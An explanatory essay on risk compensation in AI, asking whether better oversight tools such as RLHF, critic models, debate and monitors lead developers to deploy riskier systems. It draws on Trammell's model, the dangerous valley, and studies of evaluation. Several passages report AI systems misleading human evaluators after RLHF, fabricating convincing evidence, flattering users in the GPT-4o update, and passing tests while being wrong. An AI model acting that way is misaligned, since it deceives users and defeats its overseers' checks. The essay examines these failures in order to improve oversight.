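# Could better oversight tools encourage developers to deploy riskier AI systems?

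## What it would mean for an oversight tool to make deployment riskier

An oversight tool is any method that helps people find out how an AI system behaves and correct it when it behaves badly. A better tool should make a system safer if the system, the people using it and the work it does all stay the same.

A better oversight tool may change which AI systems developers choose to deploy. A company that can watch its model more closely may release a stronger model, or let the model act with less supervision, and the added danger offsets some of the safety the tool provided. Riskier behaviour in response to a safety improvement is called risk compensation. Some researchers call it behavioural adaptation, and others call it the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car-safety rules. Whether AI developers behave this way, and how much of the safety gain is lost if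 they do, are empirical questions, but the evidence is hard to interpret without a few definitions.

### The tools and the people who decide

The most familiar oversight tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the highly rated ones. A critique model points out flaws in another model's output, such as a bug in a long piece of code, so that a person or a program can judge the output better. In debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack.

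Automated monitors run while people are using the system. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, has a plan from October 2024 on its policy page that includes two kinds. Fast classifiers score a user's request and the model's answer as the answer appears. Slower checks run separately. In one version, a small, cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for a closer look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers monitoring of the company's internal use of its models.

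*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses a narrower definition of oversight. It classes RLHF as control, because RLHF acts before the system answers anyone, and reserves "oversight" for detection, review and governance. The wider usage is common and mostly harmless, but the distinction is a useful reminder that detection prevents harm only if somebody can then step in. Even an accurate monitor does not lower the risk if nobody responds to its alarms.

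A deployment decision is a choice about whether to use an AI system, how widely, and with how much freedom. It covers use inside the company as well as release to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the odds of AI causing harm depend heavily on what builders and governments choose to do, so he rejects comparing AI risk to a throw of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, no one can say how a tool affects safety without knowing how its owners will behave.

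*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives senior figures at AI developers and regulators as examples of people who decide on deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and a separate body of trustees must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

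*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to arrangements of this kind because the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own protections sufficient. This objection is especially relevant to risk compensation, because the same people who learn that a tool has lowered the risk also decide whether to take on more risk in response.

### Three effects that are easy to mistake for it

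Suppose a government laboratory publishes a good monitor, and a company cancels its own project to build an equally good one. The company then deploys exactly what it had planned to, no safer than it would have been. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a developer reduces its own safety effort because someone else has supplied some. Guest and colleagues raise this possibility for public funders, since companies already have strong reasons to pay for work that makes their systems more useful, and a grant for such work may only replace their spending. A grant that does so achieves nothing, but it doesn't make deployment riskier.

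Safety research can also speed up general AI progress. Guest and colleagues point out that RLHF made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, and a more useful product brings in money for training the next model. They also cite researchers who said that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, inspired their work on letting models handle longer texts. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects capabilities externalities and asks researchers to report them alongside their safety results.

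Faster progress may well raise risk, but it is distinct from risk compensation, in which a developer takes more risk because it believes its system is safer. If the developer never learned that the system had become safer, it would still gain the extra revenue and the borrowed ideas, but it would have no reason to compensate. RLHF is difficult to use as evidence of risk compensation because it can make a model both better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. When a model trained this way spreads quickly, its usefulness may be the whole explanation.

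Risk homeostasis is a stronger claim about the same behaviour. Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies the idea to AI and describes behaviour as adjusting "to restore the prior level of perceived risk". If that held for AI developers, no oversight tool would make deployment safer for long, and a developer that overrated its tools would end up with more real risk than before.

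Risk compensation means that people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which may offset a tenth of the gain, all of it, or more than all of it. This is a weaker claim than that people keep risk at a fixed target level, so evidence against a fixed target doesn't refute it. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, compensation usually erodes the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets, though competition may push AI companies further.

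### More risk from the same tolerance

An oversight tool can make deployment riskier without making the developer reckless, because the risk a developer takes can rise while its risk tolerance stays the same. Risk tolerance is the highest chance of serious harm that a decision-maker will accept for a given benefit, whereas risk taken is the chance of serious harm that results from the decisions made.

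Suppose a company runs AI agents on work that carries a 1% chance of serious harm each year. It is considering ten more uses, each valuable enough to justify at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk. Each would add 0.32 points, so the company rejects all ten. Then a better monitor cuts every one of these risks to a quarter. The existing work now carries a risk of 0.25%, and each new use would add 0.08 points. With the same risk tolerance as before, the company approves all ten, and its total risk rises to about 1.05%, slightly higher than before it had the monitor.

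The tool changed how much safety the company gives up for each use, and formal models of a developer's choice build on this. The company may find this a good trade, because it gains ten new uses for almost no extra risk. Outsiders may disagree if they bear much of the harm and get little of the benefit. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range in which the risk is low enough for the developer to gain from deploying but too high for society to gain.

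A developer's risk tolerance can also change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk", would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This change in OpenAI's stated limit would count as risk compensation only if better safeguards had prompted it, but the condition Fortune describes is about rivals' releases.

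### Four ways to use up the gain

A developer with a better oversight tool may deploy a more capable model than it would otherwise have risked. An accident may then be more severe, even if the tool makes one less likely. *AI Safety* (2024) compares this to a rock climber whose chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and has further to fall. The comparison's weak point is its assumption that she eventually falls, since a good enough tool might prevent the failure altogether. But if the tool only postpones the failure, the system that fails will be more powerful.

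The developer may instead keep the same model but use it for more customers or more sensitive work, or require human approval for fewer actions. Guest and colleagues expect lower risk to make a developer comfortable using a system in more cases. This response is easy to overlook because each task may be safer than before. If one task in 100,000 ends in serious harm, 4,000 tasks carry a risk of about 4%. If better oversight cuts the rate to one in 400,000, the same 4,000 tasks carry a risk of about 1%, but 10,000 tasks carry about 2.5% and 16,000 carry about 4%.

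The developer may also release earlier. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Under a rule like that, the release date depends partly on the state of the tools, and a breakthrough in monitoring could bring it forward. An earlier release can be sensible, but it gives customers and governments less time to prepare, and testers less time to find a flaw that the new tool misses.

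Finally, the developer may cut back other protections. Anthropic's plan of October 2024 had four layers: limits on access, fast classifiers, slower monitors, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. One layer can partly replace another. For example, the plan provides for partners who need adjusted safeguards and relies on vetting them to make up the difference. Such trades are ordinary engineering, but if a better classifier leads a company to relax its access limits, the company loses part of the classifier's benefit. If the classifier came from an outside laboratory, the same loss may also be described as crowding out, and an analyst should count it only once.

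### Measuring the loss

The offset is the share of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour takes away:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in risk / fall expected with behaviour unchanged)

Suppose a deployment carries a 4% risk of serious harm, and an oversight tool alone would cut this to 1%. If the developer responds by allowing more dangerous uses and the risk ends up at 2.5%, it has fallen by 1.5 percentage points instead of 3, so the developer's response has offset 50% of the tool's benefit.

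At an offset of 100%, the risk returns to its original 4%. If it rises to 5%, the offset is 133% and the tool has increased the risk. The offset can also be negative, such as when a monitor reveals problems that make the company more careful.

The calculated offset depends on how far the tool was expected to reduce risk. Suppose its makers promise a fall from 4% to 1%, but with the AI system used exactly as before, the tool lowers risk only to 2%. If the final risk is 2.5%, the developer's behaviour has offset 25% of the reduction, not 50%. The rest of the shortfall comes from the tool working less well than promised. An analyst who relies on the makers' promise will wrongly blame that part on the developer's behaviour.

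Both falls are measured from the risk of what the developer would have deployed without the tool. AI systems change so quickly that this is rarely the same as the risk of what it deployed last year. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned (closer in behaviour to what their developers intend) as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. On that view, risk could rise in the year after a tool arrives even if the tool kept it lower than it would otherwise have been, because stronger models were coming anyway.

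If the developer would have deployed the same system in the same use without the tool, the tool's effect is a clear gain. If it would have deployed a weaker system, or one under closer supervision, there is an offset to estimate. If it would have deployed nothing, the formula cannot be used, because it divides by the fall in risk expected with behaviour unchanged, and that fall is zero when there is no deployment risk to lower. The figure to report is then the rise in risk from zero to the risk of the new deployment.

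The scope for these responses depends on a developer's restraint, meaning how much safety worries hold it back from what it would otherwise deploy. A better tool can't encourage riskier choices at a company that already deploys everything it wants, as freely and as early as it wants, with no protections it would like to drop.

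## Establish what the tool improves and what people believe it improves

A developer decides how much risk to take based on how much safer it thinks a tool has made its system, but the harm depends on how much safer the system really is. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of an AI agent's serious errors, but the executives who approve releases believe it catches 90%. They think one error in ten gets through, when four in ten do. Each new task they give the agent is four times as dangerous as they expect. If they underrated the monitor instead, they would have less reason to take on new risks, and more of the monitor's safety benefit would remain.

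A company can measure what the tool improves by planting known errors in an AI system's work and counting how many its reviewers catch with and without the tool. Before anyone sees the results, it can ask the people who will approve the deployment to predict them. Studies of critique models measure how well reviewers perform, so a company that relies on these studies still has to find out what its own executives believe about the tool.

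### How researchers train and test a critique model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries by having it imitate criticisms that people had written. They then asked reviewers to find as many faults as possible in summaries written by a model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. In half the trials, the reviewers also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

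The planted flaws give the clearest measure, because whoever planted each one knew what reviewers should find. Reviewers caught 27% of these flaws alone and 45% with the model's help. About the same share of their criticisms were valid (73% alone, 71% with help), so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

Reviewers found two-thirds more of the planted flaws, but the same result means the share they missed fell by only about a quarter, from 73% to 55%. A deployment decision should rest on the drop in missed flaws, because those are the ones that reach users.

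Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT in four steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
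4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and then trained the critic to score well on it.

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example, though the researchers don't claim they were the best reviewers available. The result is less clear for bugs that ChatGPT made by itself. The paper's abstract says contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ordinary ChatGPT.

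McAleese's team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer reassessed the answer using the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference may come from which answers the critic flagged for a second review, but flagging them is itself useful.

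The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they used short code samples, with no multi-file projects, and did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also did not train a new model on the improved ratings. They assumed that better ratings would produce a better model, but noted that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. The study therefore measures how well people judge code, and using it to predict the safety of a deployed system requires the same assumption.

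### What newer tools catch and what they miss

Critics have since come into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that coding agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly, so OpenAI uses an automated reviewer alongside other monitors. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. It works much better when it has access to the whole codebase rather than only the changed lines, which partly removes the limitation to short samples.

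The 80% figure measures what developers think of the reviewer. Developers can't object to a bug that nobody has noticed, so a reviewer could get excellent reactions while missing serious errors. Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too heavily.

Automatic tests have a similar weakness. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) found that about a quarter of the AI-written code changes that passed their tests were wrong. One change to a widely used data library passed every test while ignoring an option it was supposed to handle. Adding stricter tests, which caught a quarter of these false passes, lowered the training score by 13 points. Using the stricter tests to regrade the work of a model trained without them lowered its score by about as much, which suggests that the old score had been too high.

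Some critic models help the AI system more than they help its overseers. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critic models advised six coding agents as they worked and raised the agents' success rates by 5.6% to 16.0% on a standard set of software problems. A company might reasonably deploy a more successful agent more widely, but the result doesn't show how many of the agent's remaining errors overseers would catch.

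Running several reviews helps, up to a point. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 code changes in which combining reviews improved a joint measure of missed bugs and false alarms by up to 44%. It also cites evidence that detection suffers when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Further reviews by the same model may then raise confidence but do little to improve detection.

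Whether a critic improves a judgement also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a setup in which one AI model proposed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, a second criticised them, and a weaker third judged whether they were correct. It compared this with a setup in which the judge was given only the proposer's defence of its own answer. In three of five combinations of models, the critic cut the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected correct ones. In the other two combinations, the critic had no effect.

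The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked its claims. In the two combinations that failed, the judges did far less checking once a critic had taken part, and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic. The developer may not need a full debate, since a single critique gave most of the benefit.

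*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) is the largest recent test with human judges. Across its experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two AI models and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, as in a simple version of RLHF, accuracy did not improve.

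An accuracy of 57.6% is a real improvement over guessing, which would have been right half the time, but people were still wrong on more than two questions in five. Groups of people did better, with 65.3% accuracy under weighted voting. Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A company that replaces human judges with cheaper AI judges therefore can't assume it will keep the benefit measured in people.

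A critic may also affect which problems people look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI-written safety analysis might cover collisions and mechanical failures but omit how someone with dementia might behave around the robot. Engineers who start from that analysis will tend to spend their time checking it instead of looking for hazards it left out, and their managers may give them less time because the first draft took minutes. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, but the paper is theoretical and has no new data, so the estimate deserves little weight. The proposed remedy requires little extra work, since engineers would just write their own list of hazards before asking the AI system what they have missed.

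### Approval can rise without correctness

People sometimes rate a wrong answer highly because it is persuasive, and RLHF then trains the model to give more answers like it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with up to three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs, with up to ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

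After RLHF, evaluators approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of the answers, while correctness barely improved. They also approved far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
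| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The trained model had become better at inventing convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later challenged the experiment in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages very short. In a version for the ICLR conference, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model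 could only favour answers that sounded right.

When they reran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that developers often shorten texts in training, and that real reviewers have no time to check long documents.

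The challenge makes it hard to treat the table's figures as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But it doesn't explain away the evaluators' mistakes, because they approved more wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when true answers and merely plausible ones get the same reward. This fault is most likely in work that people can't easily check, which is also where developers most need oversight tools.

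A related problem is sycophancy, in which a model endorses what the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition for when training makes it worse. If answers that endorse a user's stated belief earn more reward on average than answers that don't, training pushes the model towards agreement, whether or not the user is right. Raters who like being agreed with can create this gap. The paper proposes subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

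### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in detail. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

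Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results, released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

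The user trial was a poor check on this fault. The model had been trained partly on user approval, and the trial relied on similar signals, such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. The testers' judgement was less precise but more independent of the training.

OpenAI then said it would treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

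This episode shows that a developer with several kinds of measurement can misjudge its own model when the measurements all miss the same problem. It isn't evidence of risk compensation, because nothing in the company's accounts suggests that a better safety tool led it to release something riskier.

### How safety work creates a false sense of security

Guest and colleagues describe three ways AI safety work can lead decision-makers to underestimate risk. The most direct is that a system looks safe but isn't. In one early experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, and the human evaluators thought it had succeeded. Similarly, a developer may believe its safeguards prevent misuse until someone finds a way around them.

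Safety methods can also work well on present systems and fail on stronger ones. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, misbehaved in public. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make it behave better, but suggest the failure may have been good for the world because it did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. A better-behaved chatbot might have reassured people about future systems that RLHF can't control. This argument is speculative and would be a poor reason to leave a known fault in a product. A developer can avoid the false reassurance more simply by stating which systems it has tested a method on and whether it expects the method to keep working.

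A company may also do safety work mainly for appearances, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing. The developer may then know the true risk while regulators and customers do not. Guest and colleagues also mention that people may forget other dangers when a tool removes one. For example, a model might refuse to discuss certain viruses but still give dangerous advice about other pathogens.

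In all these cases, someone misjudges the risk. The dangerous valley is a separate problem, because a developer can enter it with accurate beliefs. Outside audits can correct a mistaken estimate, but they won't change who bears the losses from an accident.

Safety benchmarks can add to the confusion. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. From the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge and reasoning, they extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between the models. This factor accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test.

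Many of the rankings were similar. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore raise its score on either measure by building a larger model, without doing any safety work.

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is worthless, since more capable models may really make fewer accidental errors. But a company may treat the higher score as permission to deploy a model whose greater capability also makes its failures or misuse more harmful. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good either. The models in their study are now old, so a developer should repeat the calculation with current models before relying on a particular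 test.

### Better measurement can also make people more cautious

An oversight tool can make its users less confident in a model's output. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers working alone found fault with 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critic's help, they found fault with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The same model wrote the summaries in both cases, and reviewers rated them lower because they noticed more of the flaws. The "flawless" answers that lost their high ratings after a critique also suggest that critiques can lower confidence.

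If the people who approve deployments react as these reviewers did, a better tool will lead them to delay a release or keep a person in charge of more decisions, making the offset negative. This is a good reason not to assume that every improvement in oversight will encourage risk, especially when a tool reveals faults nobody had suspected.

But the reviewers were only rating summaries and had no product to launch. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company went ahead with the release. The caution may also fade once the developer has fixed the faults it knows about. Even with the critic's help, reviewers missed 55% of the planted flaws, so a developer that fixed everything they found would release more than half of those flaws while believing it had fixed them all.

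## Predict how a single developer will respond

How a developer responds to a better oversight tool depends on what the developer hopes to gain from a stronger or more widely used system, and on what it would lose if that system failed. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of this choice. In the model, safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even though the developer has no competitors, understands the risk perfectly and would rather avoid a catastrophe.

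Trammell's running example is AI that might wipe out humanity, but the same mathematics would apply to anyone deciding whether to deploy something that could go badly wrong.

### The developer's best choice

People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely people use it, or both. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the second outcome survival and gives it the probability

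P = exp(−C/S)

Trammell defines C = 0 as the highest level of capability at which survival is certain. Above that level, more capability makes survival less likely and more safety work makes it more likely.

The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe. A developer that is content with the world as it is has a high k, and one that thinks it has nothing to lose has a k of zero. Trammell measures C by the benefit it brings, so raising C from 1 to 2 is worth as much to the developer as raising it from 2 to 3, even if the second step takes a far bigger technical advance.

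The developer wants the highest expected payoff, which is

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The bracket is zero when C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, this number is negative and the developer chooses C = 0. The developer therefore deploys nothing risky until safety work exceeds the threshold k, then adds one unit of capability for each further unit of safety work.

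Substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives P = exp(−1 + k/S). As S grows, k/S shrinks, so the probability of survival falls towards exp(−1), or about 37%.

Suppose, for example, that k = 1 and that the developer has no use for any C above 3, perhaps because its customers wouldn't pay for more.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival | Survival if C had no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
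| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 42% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% | 39% |

If there is a limit to how much capability the developer wants, the chance of survival first falls and then rises as oversight tools improve. It falls while the developer uses the added safety to justify more capability, and rises once the developer has all the capability it wants.

### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

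Even a developer who wants to survive may respond to a safer technology by accepting a lower chance of survival. Trammell's explanation is that safety work makes more capability attractive by reducing the survival probability the developer gives up to get it.

At S = 2, a developer willing to accept 61% survival can have C = 1. At S = 4, it can have C = 2 with the same survival. Stopping there would exactly offset the safety gain, but the developer goes on to C = 3, which lowers survival to 47%.

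Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. In the model, carrots represent capability, potatoes represent survival, and safety work is an improvement in carrot farming that makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably respond by buying more carrots, but may buy more or fewer potatoes. A shopper who likes a fixed ratio of the two in a stew will spend some of the savings on potatoes, while one who sees them as interchangeable will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes.

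k determines how far survival and capability can substitute for each other. When k is zero, survival is worthless to the developer without capability, and capability is worthless without survival. The developer then keeps its chance of survival at 37% whatever the level of safety work, so the offset is exactly 100%. When k is above zero, the developer can get a good payoff either by protecting the life it already has or by gambling on a much better one. Safety work makes the gamble less risky, so the developer shifts towards it. If there were no ceiling, only a developer that considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe (a negative k) would become safer as S rose.

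A developer with more to lose is still safer at any given level of safety work. At S = 2, survival is 61% for a developer with k = 1 and 37% for one with k = 0. But the tool changes the careful developer's behaviour most, and the gap narrows as S rises, almost disappearing if there is no ceiling.

The developer gains little from the last part of its response. At S = 4, raising C from 2 to 3 increases its expected payoff by only about 4%, from 1.82 to 1.89, and lowers the probability of survival by 13 percentage points. A modest extra reason for caution, such as a fine or the prospect of losing an important customer, could therefore prevent much of the added risk.

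### Why compensation stops at the ceiling

Once S reaches 4 in the example, the developer has C = 3 and no reason to raise C further. More safety work then increases survival, because no rise in C offsets it. But survival returns to 61% only when S reaches 6, three times the level at which survival was first 61%, and it never quite returns to 100%.

Trammell uses air travel as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so hardly anyone would die in a crash. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile and so increased the number of crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to offset them by flying more recklessly, which would have saved passengers only a little time and money.

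The effect of an improvement therefore depends heavily on its size and starting point, even when the developer's preferences stay the same. With C fixed at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22%, but the developer's response raises it to 53%, which is higher than before the improvement and an offset of about 178%. Raising S from 2 to 16 would cut the risk to 6% with C fixed. The developer's response raises that to 17%, an offset of about 33%, so most of the benefit remains.

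Trammell points out that an abrupt ceiling is unrealistic. The benefits of more capability will probably flatten out gradually, in which case a little compensation will continue however safe the technology becomes. The ceiling is best understood as the region where the developer already has nearly everything it wants.

### When the developer misjudges the tool

So far the developer has known exactly how much safety, S, it has. Suppose it instead thinks S is twice its true value. It then chooses C = 2S − k, up to the ceiling. When the true S is 2, it chooses C = 3 instead of C = 1, and survival is 22% instead of 61%. When the true S is 1, survival is 37%, whereas a well-informed developer would deploy nothing risky.

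Overconfidence stops doing harm once a well-informed developer would also choose the maximum, C = 3. At S = 4, both developers choose it, and each has a 47% chance of survival. Overconfidence does the most harm when an accurate estimate would have led the developer to choose a lower C.

An exaggerated report on a new safety tool is more likely to make the tool harmful than a developer's long-standing optimism about safety is. If k = 0 and there is no ceiling, a developer that always believes S is twice its true value has a 14% chance of survival instead of 37%, but new safety work doesn't change that chance, because it stays at 14% as S rises. If the developer instead judges S correctly at 1, but then believes it has risen to 4 when it has only risen to 2, the new work lowers the chance of survival from 37% to 14%.

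Underrating S makes a developer more cautious. If S is 2 but a developer with k = 1 thinks it is 1, the developer still deploys nothing risky. It gives up a benefit it would have wanted, but the chance of survival stays at 100%.

### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, everybody might share the developer's preferences, and would then accept the fall in survival as a worthwhile tradeoff. The dangerous valley arises when other people stand to lose much more than the developer does. Guest and colleagues describe the valley without numbers, but a simple example shows how it works.

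Suppose deploying a system benefits the developer by 10 and society as a whole by 10. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 to the developer and 1,000 to society. The developer gains from deploying whenever the risk is below 10%, because its expected loss is then less than 10, but society gains only when the risk is below 1%.

At a risk of 12%, the developer doesn't deploy and nobody is harmed. If a new oversight tool cuts the risk to 4%, the developer expects to lose 4 and gain 10, so it deploys. Society also gains 10 but expects to lose 40, which leaves it 30 worse off than without the tool, even though the tool worked as promised. If the tool had cut the risk to 0.5%, society would have expected to lose only 5 and would have been 5 better off.

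The tool's effect also depends on the initial risk. If that risk is 8%, the developer would have deployed without the tool, so lowering it to 4% cuts society's expected loss from 80 to 40. The tool helps, even though society would still be better off without the system. Someone judging a tool needs to know whether it would change the decision to deploy, as well as how much it would lower the risk.

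Guest and colleagues add that the valley can affect anyone with influence over deployment, including regulators and researchers whose disapproval might otherwise restrain a company. It can also appear before release. If a system is dangerous during training, a better tool may lead the developer to start or continue a training run that it would otherwise have cancelled.

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the valley formally in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A single developer sells an AI product to a population of households, and its use may harm people other than the buyer. When the expected harm is low, the developer and society both favour release, and when it is high, neither does. In between, the developer releases a product that society would withhold. The size of this range depends on how much of the harm reaches the developer. If there are nine households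 and the developer suffers as much as one of them, the total harm is ten times the developer's own, as in the example above.

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer can also be more optimistic about the risk than society is, which moves the valley. If the developer in the example thinks every risk is half its true size, it will deploy at any true risk below 20%. The tool that cut the risk from 12% to 4% then does no harm, because this developer would have deployed at 12% anyway. But a tool that cuts the risk from 30% to 12% does a great deal of harm, because the developer would not have deployed without it. Optimism also makes it less effective to charge developers for the damage they cause, since that leads them to the right decision only if they expect as much damage as society does.

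The developer in this model can also try the product on a limited group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. It does so when it expects the harm it would suffer from full release to exceed what customers will pay. If a tool lowers that expected harm below what customers will pay, the developer may skip the trial and release to everyone. A developer that suffers none of the harm would have released to everyone anyway, so the tool can't make it release more widely.

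Trammell's model can easily produce the valley too. Suppose the public gets the same benefit C as the developer but has more to lose, with a k of 10 instead of 1. The public's payoff is 10 if the developer doesn't deploy the system. If the developer does deploy it, the public's expected payoff is 6.7 at S = 2, 6.1 at S = 4, 8.9 at S = 8 and 10.8 at S = 16, so the public is better off with deployment only at S = 16. The developer's expected payoff rises at each step, from 1.2 to 3.3.

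### How large the benefit is

The depth of the U depends on how much the developer could gain compared with what it already has. Survival is lowest when S equals the ceiling plus k, and at that point it is

exp(−ceiling / (ceiling + k))

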